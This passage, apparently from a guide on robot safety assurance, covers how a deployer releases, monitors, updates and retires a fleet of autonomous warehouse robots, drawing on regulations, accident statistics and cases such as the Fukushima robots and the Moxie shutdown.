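In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, covering workplaces, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, aviation and the environment, discussed what they expect from makers of autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) summarises the discussion without attributing views to individual bodies, so the summary is a guide to their thinking and not a set of legal requirements.

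They want the safety case to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. They expect tests to show that the safety system is independent of the AI. They also look for evidence that operators can intervene when they need to, that the robot can recover from malfunctions, and that its designers considered several options before choosing one. The amount of evidence should match the complexity of the robot's task.

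For the warehouse, an assessor could test independence by crashing the main software while the robot is driving towards a dummy. To check the paperwork, the assessor could pick one claim and trace it back to the original measurements, including the date, the software version and who took them. If the only evidence is a slide marked "testing successful", the assessor should treat the claim as unsupported.

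The riskier the design, the more independent its assessor should be. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a high-risk design may need reviewers from another organisation, while co-workers from outside the design team may be enough for a low-risk design.

Abeywickrama and colleagues favour reusable templates, which could save time and remind authors of things they might forget. Templates also make it easy to copy an argument that doesn't fit. If the safety case for a warehouse with a level floor includes a paragraph about ramps, a reviewer should question whether anyone checked the rest.

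Software can also produce some of the evidence. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes how RoboChart's development tool runs model checkers and writes a report of the results. Engineers can repeat the proofs whenever the design changes, which helps keep the assurance case current. They still have to check that the model matches the robot.

### Release, limited release or refusal

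The deployer should set the criteria for accepting the robot before the final tests, because a nearly finished project creates pressure to lower them. If the safety case has gaps, the deployer can still approve the robot for a more limited job that it may be fit to do.

| Question | Release | Limited release | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone have a supported claim? | Yes | No, but the restriction prevents the remaining hazards | No, and they could still arise |
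| Do proofs, simulations and trials agree? | Yes, or engineers have found and corrected the cause of any difference | They differ only in conditions that the restriction excludes | They differ and nobody knows why |
| Does the evidence apply to the installed version? | Yes | Only for some functions, and the others stay disabled | Nobody can say which version the tests used |
| Did the robot reach a safe state in every final trial? | Yes | Yes, within the restricted conditions | No, and the cause is unknown or uncorrected |
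| What happens at the edge of the domain? | The robot recognises it and responds safely | A barrier keeps the robot well inside | The robot carries on |

One answer in the last column is enough for refusal, however good the others are. A thousand successful stops don't make up for one unexplained failure, because the robot could fail the same way with a picker in its path.

A limited release works only if the restriction removes the hazard that the safety evidence doesn't cover. If the doubt concerns the arm, the deployer can fold it, lock it mechanically and use the robot as a cart. If the doubt concerns kneeling pickers, the deployer can fence the aisle. A "no kneeling" sign isn't enough, and neither is an instruction to "use with extra care", which doesn't restrict anything.

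A limited release should be used to discover hazards nobody had listed, such as pickers using a parked robot as a step to reach the top shelf. It should not be an experiment to find out whether the robot hurts people. Four robots working for three months log about 5,000 hours, and even if they finish without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the rate is still 600 dangerous failures per million hours. The robots must therefore have a convincing safety case for the limited job before the release begins.

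The deployer should also decide in advance what would end or widen the limited release. If a robot fails to stop and no one can explain why, the deployer should take all the robots out of use that day. Wider use should depend on new evidence about the missing claim, not on a planned date. Whoever signs the decision needs the authority to refuse, and shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the robots starting on time.

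## Operating, maintaining and changing the robot

The deployer has to check that the real warehouse matches the one described in the safety case, and keep the two matched as brakes wear, software changes and people move shelves. In the US, the mobile robot standard R15.08 now has a third part on these duties, which A3 (2026) published on 23 April 2026. According to ANSI (2026), it emphasises risk assessment, people's safety over the machine's whole life, and managing changes to both the robot's application and its "current operating environment". In part 1, according to ANSI, the manufacturer documents a "specified operating environment". Much of the deployer's work is comparing these two environments. The standard for fixed robots has had a similar part for users since October 2025, which The Robot Report says covers requirements missing from ISO's standards.

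### Commissioning the fleet

Commissioning starts with a walk through every aisle, carrying the operating domain table, a light meter, a tape measure and a spirit level. Suppose the floor near one packing bay drops 3 cm per metre but is recorded as level in the table. Few people would notice the slope, but it reduces a descending robot's braking from 2 to about 1.7 m/s² and increases the separation distance the robot needs at top speed from 2.08 m to 2.30 m. Capping speed on the slope at 1 m/s reduces that distance to 1.95 m.

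The walk should also cover places where a robot could trap someone against the building. CDC (1985) investigated the death of the American die-casting operator in 1984 and found that none of the workers seemed to have recognised the danger of a fixed pole that created a pinch point behind the robot. Roof columns beside a robot lane could also create pinch points.

Engineers then measure stopping distances at the site, with the heaviest carton and on the smoothest stretch of floor. The longest stop matters more than the average, so if ten stops average 58 cm but one took 70 cm, the engineers plan for 70 cm.

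Every robot needs a test of every safety function. For a fleet of 20 robots with eight functions each, at five minutes per test, this takes just over 13 hours. Testing only one robot could miss a scanner that a technician mounted too high on another, or test settings left in its controller. Each test should include the restart. For example, resetting the button after an emergency stop must not be enough to start the robot.

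ANSI describes part 1 of the standard as mainly for workplaces where the people who interact with the robots are trained. Those people include cleaners and Christmas temps. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found that 114 of the 158 robot-related claims in the service sector came from the temporary help industry, mostly from people placed in factories. A signature on a training form is weak evidence that someone has learned anything, so before a first shift, each person should press a stop button, release a robot's wheel brakes by hand and show where not to stand.

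The deployer can then expand in stages: one robot in a closed aisle, one among trained pickers, four robots, and finally all 20. Some problems appear only when many robots run together. Four robots form six possible pairs and 20 form 190, so a junction conflict that never occurred in the trial could happen daily in the full fleet.

### What to watch, and when to withdraw a robot

| Record | What a change could mean | When to act |
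|---|---|---|
| Protective stops | More: a dirty scanner or a busier aisle. Fewer: a scanner that is missing people | Withdraw a robot that has no stops in a shift while others in the same aisles have their usual number |
| Near misses | A new habit among pickers, a blind corner or a fault | Withdraw the whole fleet after any unexplained failure to stop for a person |
| Supervisor interventions | Unfamiliar stock, a poor map or a software fault | Park some robots if the wait for help exceeds two minutes |
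| Sensor drift | A knocked or ageing scanner | Withdraw a robot whose reading of a fixed post at the charging dock is more than 10 cm out |
| Brake wear | Longer stops | Withdraw a robot whose braking falls below 1.8 m/s² |

The robot can measure its own brake wear, because its wheel sensors record how quickly it slows down in each stop. The 2.08 m zone makes no allowance for wear, so the integrator could enlarge it to 2.25 m, which is enough for braking as weak as 1.8 m/s². If braking weakens by 0.01 m/s² a week, it reaches that limit after 20 weeks. Replacing the brakes at 1.85 m/s² leaves a margin of five weeks.

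Small changes in the number of rare events usually mean little. A fleet that averages four near misses a month will have nine or more in a month about once every four years by chance. Five in one month is unremarkable, but nine deserves an investigation. If even one robot fails to stop for a person and the cause is unknown, the whole fleet has to stop, because all 20 robots run the same software.

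Interventions need attention early, because 50% more requests would triple the average wait for a supervisor who is already busy half the time.

### When safety records become surveillance

The same logs can show which picker works slowest and who steps in front of robots most often. Workers have good reason to object if managers use safety data to set targets or discipline people. This also damages safety, because pickers who expect a disciplinary warning for every near miss will stop reporting them, and near misses will appear to fall even if they haven't.

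The deployer can track most of the trends in the table without identifying anyone. For example, the robot can record that a person was 0.8 m away without storing an image of their face. But investigators sometimes need to know who was there so they can ask what happened. A written agreement with staff can allow this while forbidding the use of the data for discipline or performance reviews. In Germany, works councils have a legal say in introducing equipment that can monitor employees, so the deployer should raise the matter before buying the robots.

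### Deaths and injuries around robots

The most detailed American count of deaths comes from Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries by keyword, reviewed the results manually, and identified 41 deaths, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile robots. In 32 cases the robot struck or crushed someone while moving under its own power.

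At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. The records include the type of maintenance for 17 of these cases, and 12 of those 17 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. People are least likely to shut a machine down for small jobs like these.

The count is probably too low, because some descriptions were short and the search left out terms such as "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot). ISHN reports that an earlier search of the same census by government researchers found 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, 20 more in a shorter period, so the total depends heavily on how researchers search and what they count as a robot. The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but Layne points out that later records contain more detail. The study gives no rate per robot or per hour of exposure. Most of the deaths appear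 to have involved traditional industrial robots, so these figures are a poor guide to how dangerous a mobile fleet is.

Newer studies mostly cover injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 accidents in federal reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso, while the 23 accidents with mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures. South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*.

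Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related compensation claims in Ohio from 2001 to 2020, only 5.9% of which involved mobile robots. Most claims were minor, and the annual number fell by 51% over the period. The researchers suggest that better safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but they didn't measure how many people worked near robots, so the drop could also reflect fewer exposed workers. At least 19% of the claims involved a robot with its power off, when people can still strain their backs or trip over the machine.

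### Working inside the danger area

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires designers to place maintenance points outside the danger zone and make maintenance possible while the machine is stopped. Where this is technically impossible, they must provide another safe method. People must be able to isolate the machine from every energy source, lock the isolator if reconnection could endanger someone, and release any stored energy safely.

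For a wheel change on the warehouse robot, this could mean:

1. Remove the robot from the fleet software and drive it to the service bay.
2. Lower the arm to its rest, so that it can't fall.
3. Turn off the isolator. Each technician fits a personal padlock and keeps the key.
4. Wait for the motor electronics to discharge.
5. Try to start the robot, to make sure that the isolator has worked.

The battery is still charged after these steps, so work on it needs its own procedure. The position of the safety switch also matters. Suresh and colleagues mention an automated vehicle whose wheel moved and ran over a worker's hand as the worker reached underneath for the switch. A switch at waist height would have kept the hand away from the wheel.

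Personal padlocks protect against a restart by someone who thinks the area is empty. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) describes such a restart at a food plant in South Korea in September 2026. Staff stopped a pallet-loading robot after a fault, dealt with the problem and told everyone to leave. They then restarted the machine without noticing that a contractor was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. It crushed him, and he died four days later. If he had held a key that the machine needed to start, the staff could not have restarted it while he was inside.

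A door switch gives less protection because it detects only whether the door is closed. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes how an American worker went into a machine in 2019 to find a fault in a laser and closed the interlocked door. The robot arm then struck the worker, causing severe internal injuries.

Some faults show up only when the robot moves, so workers can't padlock its power off while they check for them. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 63-year-old American worker who adjusted a sensor in 2018 and asked for a restart to check the repair. The worker watched two full cycles, stepped in during the third, and was killed by a robot.

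Reduced speed and an enabling device make this kind of work safer. An enabling device is a handheld switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch halfway in, and it stops if they let go or squeeze harder, since a frightened person may do either. At 0.25 m/s, the usual cap on arm speed for such work, a robot with the warehouse robot's brakes would travel about 19 cm if the technician took half a second to react, compared with 1.2 m at 1.2 m/s. Everyone inside needs their own device, because each switch detects only the reaction of the person holding it.

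### Changes that undo earlier evidence

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Reaction time, proofs about the old version | Timing tests, the proofs, a full-speed stop |
| Retrained model | Miss rates for every posture | The whole detection test, group by group |
| New gripper | Force limits, grip during a power cut | Force and pressure measurements, a drop test |
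| Moved shelf | Sight lines, escape space | A walk through the aisle, the speed limit at that point |

A moved shelf is the easiest change to overlook, because nobody has touched the robot. If the shelf now hides pickers from the robot until they are 1.08 m away, the robot's safe speed there falls from 1.2 to 0.5 m/s. If the move puts a rack at people's backs, the arm's speed limit near their chests falls from 0.49 to 0.20 m/s.

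A new attachment can also change which requirements apply. ANSI (2023) classifies a mobile robot as type A if it is a bare autonomous platform, type B if it has a conveyor or lift, and type C if it has an arm. Adding an arm to a type B robot therefore makes it type C.

### The EU test for substantial modification

EU law attaches new duties to a change only if it is a substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation sets four conditions, and all of them have to hold:

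1. Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The change makes it necessary either to add guards or protective devices that require altering the existing safety controls, or to take extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

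| Change to the warehouse robot | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Replacing worn brakes with identical ones | No, this is maintenance |
| Installing an update that the manufacturer planned and assessed | No |
| Fitting an unplanned longer arm that needs another scanner wired into the safety controller | Yes |
| Fitting an unplanned taller mast that needs a counterweight | Yes |
| Retraining the detector without the manufacturer, then lowering the top speed because it misses more people | Probably not, since the remedy is neither a protective device nor a matter of strength or stability |

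Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. They must assess it, declare on their sole responsibility that it complies, and involve a notified body where the law requires one. If the warehouse's own technicians fit the longer arm, the warehouse becomes the manufacturer. If it hires an integrator, the integrator normally becomes the manufacturer, and the contract should say so. According to the preamble to the EU Regulation, nobody has to repeat tests on machines in the same installation that the change doesn't affect. Private individuals who modify their own robots for their own use are exempt. Dealers and importers face a lower threshold, because they take on these duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

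As the last row of the table shows, a change that makes a detector miss more people may fall outside the legal definition, even though it makes the robot more dangerous. Under the preamble, manufacturers should assess the software updates they foresee, but this does not cover a model that the deployer retrained itself. A deployer should therefore use the legal test to decide who has to sign the declaration, and the safety case to decide what to test again.

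### One update, from proposal to rollback

Suppose the robots run version 3.4 of their software, and the manufacturer offers 3.5. The new version's retrained detector recognises trolleys better, so the robots can steer around them. The manufacturer expects false stops to fall from one per robot every hour to one every two hours. The laser scanner still triggers the protective stop by itself.

A one-page proposal lists what will change, which claims in the safety case depend on it, who can approve it and how to return to version 3.4. It also sets the limits that would end the rollout, before anyone has seen a result.

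**Regression tests.** These check whether an update has broken something that used to work. Engineers run each version on the same 500,000 recorded encounters.

| Version | Missed standing or walking people (450,000 encounters) | Missed kneeling people (50,000 encounters) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| 3.6 | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Version 3.5 has fewer misses overall, but it misses 80% more kneeling people, so the deployer rejects it. The manufacturer adds images of kneeling people and sends 3.6, which passes. The engineers then repeat the stopping tests, because a larger model can slow down the computer it shares with other software. An extra 0.05 s of reaction time would add 14 cm to the separation distance.

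In a partial rollout, two robots run version 3.6 for two weeks, a total of 384 robot-hours. They would make 384 false stops at the old rate and 192 at the promised rate, so the trial can easily confirm that improvement. It is much less useful for measuring how often the detector misses people, because the robots meet only about 7,700 people, and a detector that misses one person in 10,000 would have a 46% chance of missing none of them. As with a limited release, the safety evidence must therefore be gathered before the rollout begins.

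**Rollback.** By the sixth day, the two robots have had four near misses, exceeding the proposal's limit of three. They now steer smoothly around parked trolleys, but in doing so they swing into the path where pickers walk. The recorded encounters could not have revealed this problem because the robots in them stopped instead of steering around the trolleys.

The supervisor parks both robots, and a technician reinstalls the old software, which the manufacturer has signed again under a new version number. The technician also restores the old maps and settings, because version 3.4 may not be able to read files that 3.6 changed. Each robot then repeats a short acceptance test. The team should have rehearsed all this before the rollout, because a failed rollback leaves the warehouse with neither version.

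People may also have adapted to the new version. If pickers have started leaving trolleys in the lane because the robots go around them, robots running the old software will stop at every trolley. The deployer has to tell the pickers what has changed, and the hazard log needs a new row for robots that leave their lane.

A reviewer can pick any robot in the warehouse and ask which version it runs, what has changed since the safety case and which tests have been repeated. If the answers take a day to find, the warehouse probably isn't controlling changes to its robots.

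### Keeping the safety case up to date

After a few years of updates, few people will remember which evidence depends on which version. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes a Continuous Assurance Framework that would link every claim to its evidence throughout design, operation and later changes.

The team has built tools for the design stage, including a plugin for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a model. When an engineer saves changes to the list of properties to check, the plugin reruns the calculations and rewrites the matching part of the safety argument. The team tried it on a model of an illustrative nuclear inspection robot. Engineers still have to link the results of the other verification tool by hand and manually add the labels that later stages would need.

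The rest is still a proposal. During operation, monitors would reopen a claim if one of its assumptions failed or if confidence in it fell below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update, software would help sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would renew the evidence according to its cost and importance for safety. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a robot in service. Automatic rewriting is also risky because, if the model no longer matches the robot, the plugin will produce an argument that looks up to date but doesn't describe the actual robot.

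A deployer can get much of the benefit from a spreadsheet with one row per claim, listing its evidence, the software version and the assumptions behind it. When someone moves a shelf, the deployer can search for every claim that mentions its aisle.

### Investigating and reporting incidents

After an injury, staff should first free and treat the person. They should then leave the robot where it is, photograph the area and copy the logs before anyone restarts the software, because restarting may overwrite them. The supervisor should park every robot running the same software version until investigators know whether those robots could do the same thing.

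An investigation that concludes only that "the picker wasn't looking" has stopped too early. In the South Korean case, asking why the machine could start with a person inside is more useful than blaming whoever restarted it, because the answer leads to a change that also protects people on the next shift. The same questions apply to near misses, where people can learn what to change before anyone is hurt.

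US employers have to report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital within 24 hours. The deployer should also tell the manufacturer, because other warehouses may be running the same robot with the same fault. The federal figures on these incidents miss many cases because they cover only workers under federal enforcement, who make up about half of US workers according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026).

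Poor descriptions limit what anyone can learn from these reports. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that the US has no standard codes for robot-related injuries. In 55% of the Ohio claims they studied, Suresh and colleagues could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether its power was on. A useful report on a warehouse accident would give the robot's type and software version, its speed and load, whether it was working normally or under maintenance, what the person was doing, and which safety functions activated.

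## Taking a robot out of service

Repairs and updates can keep a robot working for years, but eventually the deployer has to take it out of service for good. How hard that is depends largely on choices the manufacturer made before the first robot shipped.

In their white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, Luckcuck and colleagues ask designers to decide whether a robot will be removed whole or in parts, and to assess how that will affect the environment. Designers will probably need several methods, including simulation and physical tests, to prove that people can reach or remove a robot even if it has failed.

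The warehouse can do a physical test in its narrowest aisle. An engineer unplugs the robot's battery while the arm is holding the heaviest carton, and two people try to get the robot out. If the robot weighs 200 kg and its wheels are locked, dragging it takes about 1,200 N of force, which is too much for most pairs. If they release the brakes by hand first, about 40 N is enough.

Releasing the brakes creates a new hazard near the packing bay, where the floor drops 3 cm per metre. Ignoring friction, a free-rolling robot would reach its normal top speed of 1.2 m/s within about 2.5 m. The release should therefore be a lever that someone has to hold, so that letting go locks the wheels again.

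Design also affects how long a robot lasts. *RoboTed* (2020), an ethical risk assessment of a robot teddy bear, lists two hazards, that the toy can't be repaired and that it ends up in landfill, and recommends replaceable parts, especially the battery. For nuclear robots, Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the safety case should cover battery disposal and long-term degradation.

### When to stop repairing

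| Trigger | What to try first | When to retire the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | Replace the part | Repairs no longer restore the performance that the safety case assumes |
| Software without support | Pay for longer support | Support has ended and the robot can't work safely without a network |
| A flaw that nobody has repaired | Isolate the robot or restrict its job | The flaw could still defeat a safety function |
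| Changed use | Reassess the robot for the new job | It fails, or adapting it costs more than a suitable replacement |
| The maker's closure | Find another source of parts and updates | It depends on the maker's servers, or has a dangerous fault that nobody can fix |

The deployer should agree on these triggers before buying the robots, because in a busy December a manager can always find a reason to run a worn robot for another month.

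A fleet of robots is harder to keep in service after its maker closes if the robots accept only updates signed by the maker. They will reject an outside engineer's fix, even if it is correct. A purchase contract can require the maker to deposit its source code and signing key with an independent company, which releases them if the maker closes. That company has to guard the key well, because a thief who copied it could sign harmful updates for every customer's robots.

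### The procedure

| Step | How to check it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Withdraw the robot's tasks | Its job list is empty, and it rejects a test job | It drives off while a technician is beside it |
| 2. Move it to the service bay | It stands on level floor, away from exits and robot lanes | Staff dismantle it where other robots are driving |
| 3. Stop it and lock the power off | It doesn't move when someone tries to start it | Someone restarts it by mistake |
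| 4. Release stored energy | The arm is on its rest, any springs are secure, the motor circuits show no voltage and the battery is out | The arm falls, or a cut cable starts a fire |
| 5. Remove it from the fleet software | The fleet list shows 19 robots, not 20 | Orders wait for a robot that has left the building |
| 6. Revoke its credentials | The server refuses its old key | A buyer or thief can connect to the fleet |
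| 7. Copy the safety records, then wipe maps and recordings | A recovery program finds nothing on the robot, and someone has checked the servers too | The next owner gets the building's layout and images of the pickers |
| 8. Separate the battery, electronics, oils and metal | Each recipient gives a receipt | A shredder cuts into the battery |
| 9. File the records | A colleague can trace the robot from its serial number | Nobody can pass on a recall notice |

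The technician takes the battery out before wiping the computer, so the computer needs another source of power. A bench power supply connected only to the computer provides it without powering the motors.

The first steps resemble those in Magazino's *TORU 5.5 Decommissioning* (2025), a manual page for a warehouse robot. The robot must be standing still with no job assigned. The owner then presses the emergency stop, turns off a key switch and removes the key so nobody can switch the robot on again. For disposal, Magazino mostly refers owners to national law. The page has no steps for wiping data, revoking credentials or removing the robot from a fleet.

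A robot in storage is not fully retired, since its battery still needs maintenance. Magazino advises leaving the battery about half full and charging it for two hours at least every six months, because a long shutdown can drain it too deeply. On that schedule, 20 stored robots would need at least 80 hours of charging a year, and if they are forgotten, their batteries will age with nobody checking them.

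A reviewer can audit a finished retirement by picking a serial number from the original purchase order and asking where that robot is now. The reviewer should see a receipt for the battery and a record of who wiped the data, and should try connecting to the fleet with the robot's old key.

### Energy left in a dead robot

The warehouse arm has 24 kg of moving parts. If their centre of mass falls by 1 m, they release about 235 J, five times the energy of the carton that fell on a kneeling picker's head in the earlier example. A technician should therefore lower the arm while its motors still work. If the motors have failed, a strap or hoist has to hold the arm before anyone releases its brakes. Some arms contain springs that carry part of the arm's weight, and these can fly out if someone unbolts the arm without securing them.

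Battery disposal needs its own plan. Burro, which makes farm robots, tells owners in *End of Life* to shut the machine down fully and disconnect the batteries. Lithium iron phosphate batteries then have to go to a recycler that can handle large lithium-ion batteries.

A battery in storage should stay about half charged, but a contractor who will dismantle it may need it discharged. The deployer therefore has to decide where the battery is going before anyone prepares it. Warehouse staff shouldn't try to drain a damaged battery, because it can catch fire.

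### Wiping data in more than one place

Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where it is stored, so recovery software may still find the contents. It's safer to encrypt the robot's storage from its first day and destroy the key at retirement. If the storage was never encrypted, the technician has to use a dedicated erasure tool or destroy the drive.

Wiping a robot before selling it does not delete any copies of its data on the fleet server, in backups or with the manufacturer. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) reported that a researcher could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's whole active fleet. The deployer should ask the manufacturer to delete its copies and confirm the deletion in writing.

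Learned components can carry old information into new machines. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, treats deleting or archiving learned models and preventing learned behaviour from persisting by accident as parts of retirement. If the warehouse copied a driving model into its next fleet, for example, the new robots might brake as if they had the old robots' brakes. The paper also recommends selective forgetting throughout a robot's working life, which leaves less to delete at retirement.

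Before wiping the robot's data, the technician has to copy the safety records that the Machinery Regulation requires. If the robot has been in an accident, nobody should wipe it until the investigators agree.

### Reuse, resale, recycling and disposal

| Option | When it makes sense | Main risk | Who is responsible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse at another site | The robot is sound and suits that site | Staff keep the old site's settings | The same deployer |
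| Resale | The robot is sound and the maker still supports it | The buyer doesn't know its history | The buyer for running it safely, the maker for its original design |
| Recycling | The robot is worn out or unsafe | A battery fire during dismantling | The waste company, although the deployer may keep some duties until treatment is complete |
| Disposal | Nobody can reuse or recycle the part | Oil or other pollutants escape | The same as for recycling |

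Reuse generally saves the most material, but a robot the warehouse retired because of an unrepaired safety flaw is no safer in someone else's building. Its parts that are in good condition may still be useful. If a technician moves its scanner to another robot, a record of the scanner's age and past faults should go with it.

Selling a used robot within the EU doesn't normally make the seller its manufacturer, unless the seller has substantially modified it. A company that imports a used robot from outside the EU may also take on the manufacturer's duties. The buyer becomes the deployer and has to protect the people who work near the robot.

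After a robot is resold, its original maker can still be liable for a design defect, but EU product liability law generally ends injured people's claims ten years after the product first went on the market. If the robot is resold eight years after that date, two years remain for such claims. Contract and employment law vary between countries, so the buyer and seller should agree in the sale contract who handles recalls, updates and known faults.

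The buyer also needs the manual, the declaration of conformity and the repair history. The warehouse's safety case doesn't transfer, because it covers that warehouse's aisles. Wiping the robot may also have reset its protective zone to a factory value too short for the new site, so the buyer has to commission it again.

### Battery and electronic waste rules

The waste rules of the European Union's Batteries Regulation have applied since 18 August 2025. They require the deployer to keep used batteries apart from other waste and hand them over through a designated collection system. Nobody may dispose of a collected battery or burn it for energy.

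A battery's category determines who has to collect it. EWRN's *Batteries Regulation guidance document* (2025), from a network of national electronic waste registers, lists batteries for service robots and forklift trucks as industrial. A wheeled robot's battery could also seem to fit the category for e-scooter batteries, which covers sealed batteries of up to 25 kg that drive wheeled vehicles. The guidance isn't binding, but it gives the warehouse a sensible starting point.

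Producers of industrial batteries must take them back free of charge, whatever their brand or condition, even from someone who never bought anything from them. This should help a deployer whose robot maker has closed. Distributors have a similar duty for the types of battery they sell, but not for products with the battery still inside. The law protects private users from the cost of dismantling industrial batteries at home, but it doesn't protect companies from dismantling costs. A battery that is hard to remove can therefore endanger the contractor and cost the warehouse money.

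A used battery can be put to further use. If it has become waste, its holder must be able to show the authorities a test of its condition, a contract or invoice for the further use, and proof of suitable protection during transport.

The rest of the robot may fall outside the EU's electronic waste law. *Directive 2012/19/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) excludes non-road mobile machinery "made available exclusively for professional use". EWRN explains that the exclusion also requires the machine to carry its own power source and to need to move to do its work. The warehouse robot appears to meet every condition, but it would lose the exclusion if its maker also sold the model to households.

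Manufacturers' instructions differ accordingly. MiR's *Disposal* says the company's mobile robots are outside the directive, although owners must still recycle the batteries. Doosan Robotics' *Disposal and Environment* tells European sellers of its robot arms to register under the directive. The exclusion for mobile machinery doesn't apply to an arm bolted to a bench, because the arm doesn't have to travel to do its job.

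Producers have to provide for the collection of professional equipment that the directive covers. The warehouse can't rely on this for an excluded robot, so it should negotiate take-back in the purchase contract. The warehouse's computers and probably its charging docks still count as electronic waste even if the robots don't.

Household robots are simpler to dispose of. Private owners can return electronic waste free of charge, and iRobot's *Product End of Life and Recycling* directs EU owners to take used batteries to the dealer or a collection point.

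### The robots left inside Fukushima

After the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, its operator, TEPCO, sent remotely controlled robots into places where radiation was too high for people. In October 2011 a robot called Quince lost its communication cable inside the Unit 2 reactor building and stayed there. In April 2015 a snake-like robot stopped about three hours into a survey of Unit 1's containment vessel, and TEPCO cut its cable and abandoned it. In February 2017 TEPCO also abandoned a robot that got stuck inside Unit 2's containment vessel.

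A mission can still be useful if the robot is lost. The 2015 robot, for example, had already sent back radiation and temperature readings. Sending workers to recover it could have harmed them, so leaving it was safer.

But a failed robot can block the next one, and it adds to the radioactive waste that someone must eventually remove. Designers can plan for this by choosing where a failing robot should stop and how another machine could pull it out. Operators can also withdraw a robot before it fails. A week before the 2017 loss, TEPCO withdrew a cleaning robot after about two hours because radiation was degrading the camera. Turning back early leaves some of the work undone, but it can save the robot and keep the route open.

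The warehouse has a mild version of the problem if a robot breaks down in a freezer or under a damaged rack. Each robot should have a tow point that another machine can hook onto, and staff should know when to leave a broken-down robot alone.

### Moxie and the closing of its maker

The American company Embodied made Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost parents several hundred dollars. In December 2024 the company told customers that it was shutting down and that the robots would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024).

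The robots worked and were easy to reach, but they depended on Embodied's servers. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied blamed its closure on an investor's last-minute withdrawal. It offered no refunds, but said it would try to prioritize purchases from the last 30 days if someone bought the company or its assets. It also told customers that no one could replicate the cloud services locally.

That turned out to be too pessimistic. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* later offered software that let owners run Moxie from a computer at home. According to *What Happens When Robots Die?*, which argues for end-of-life standards in robotics, a group of former engineers worked on the project, which preserved features such as reading activities. But owners had to install an update before the servers shut down on 30 January 2025.

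Parents also couldn't tell what would happen to recordings of their children. Embodied promised to delete personal data when it dissolved, but if someone bought the company, the data would go to the buyer, who would decide how to use them.

For some children, the loss was also emotional. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* quotes a Moxie asking its owner to share a special memory before they said goodbye. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) asked 72 people who was responsible for children's suffering when the robot stopped. They named the company most often, but also developers, marketers, parents and government. Some wanted the company to manage its money better, while others wanted robots that would keep working if the company closed. The second is easier to put in a contract, because no company can promise that it will never fail.

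Before buying the robots, the warehouse can test how much they depend on the maker's servers. With the aisles empty, staff disconnect the site from the internet for a day and check which functions stop. If the robots can't take jobs without the servers, the warehouse needs a local version of the fleet software while the maker still has staff to install it. A promise to release one later is risky because the maker may run out of money first, as Moxie's maker did before the robot's rescue was arranged.

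### How little attention retirement gets

Yang and colleagues mention "eventual decommissioning" as the end of a robot's life, but the five core stages of their guidance end with deployment. When they compare other surveys of the field, they define the whole life cycle as running from research and design to operation and continuous improvement, so a survey could meet their criterion without mentioning retirement.

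Retirement is unusually difficult in the nuclear industry, yet the white paper by Luckcuck and colleagues has 16 numbered points on design and only five on maintenance, recovery and retirement combined. *Rip Moxie*, by Jonas, Tanaka and Su, describes the same imbalance in consumer products, where companies often carefully design how people begin a relationship with a social robot but pay far less attention to how that relationship ends.

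EU machinery law requires manufacturers to consider how their robots will be dismantled and scrapped, and the battery rules are detailed. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require products to let users permanently remove their data and manufacturers that are closing to warn their users. But none of these laws requires a closing manufacturer to hand over the server software that its robots need.

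Some of the imbalance is reasonable, because a robot can hurt someone on any working day but is retired only once. Still, a manufacturer can easily design in a tow point and a removable battery, which a technician may be unable to add safely after the robot has failed.
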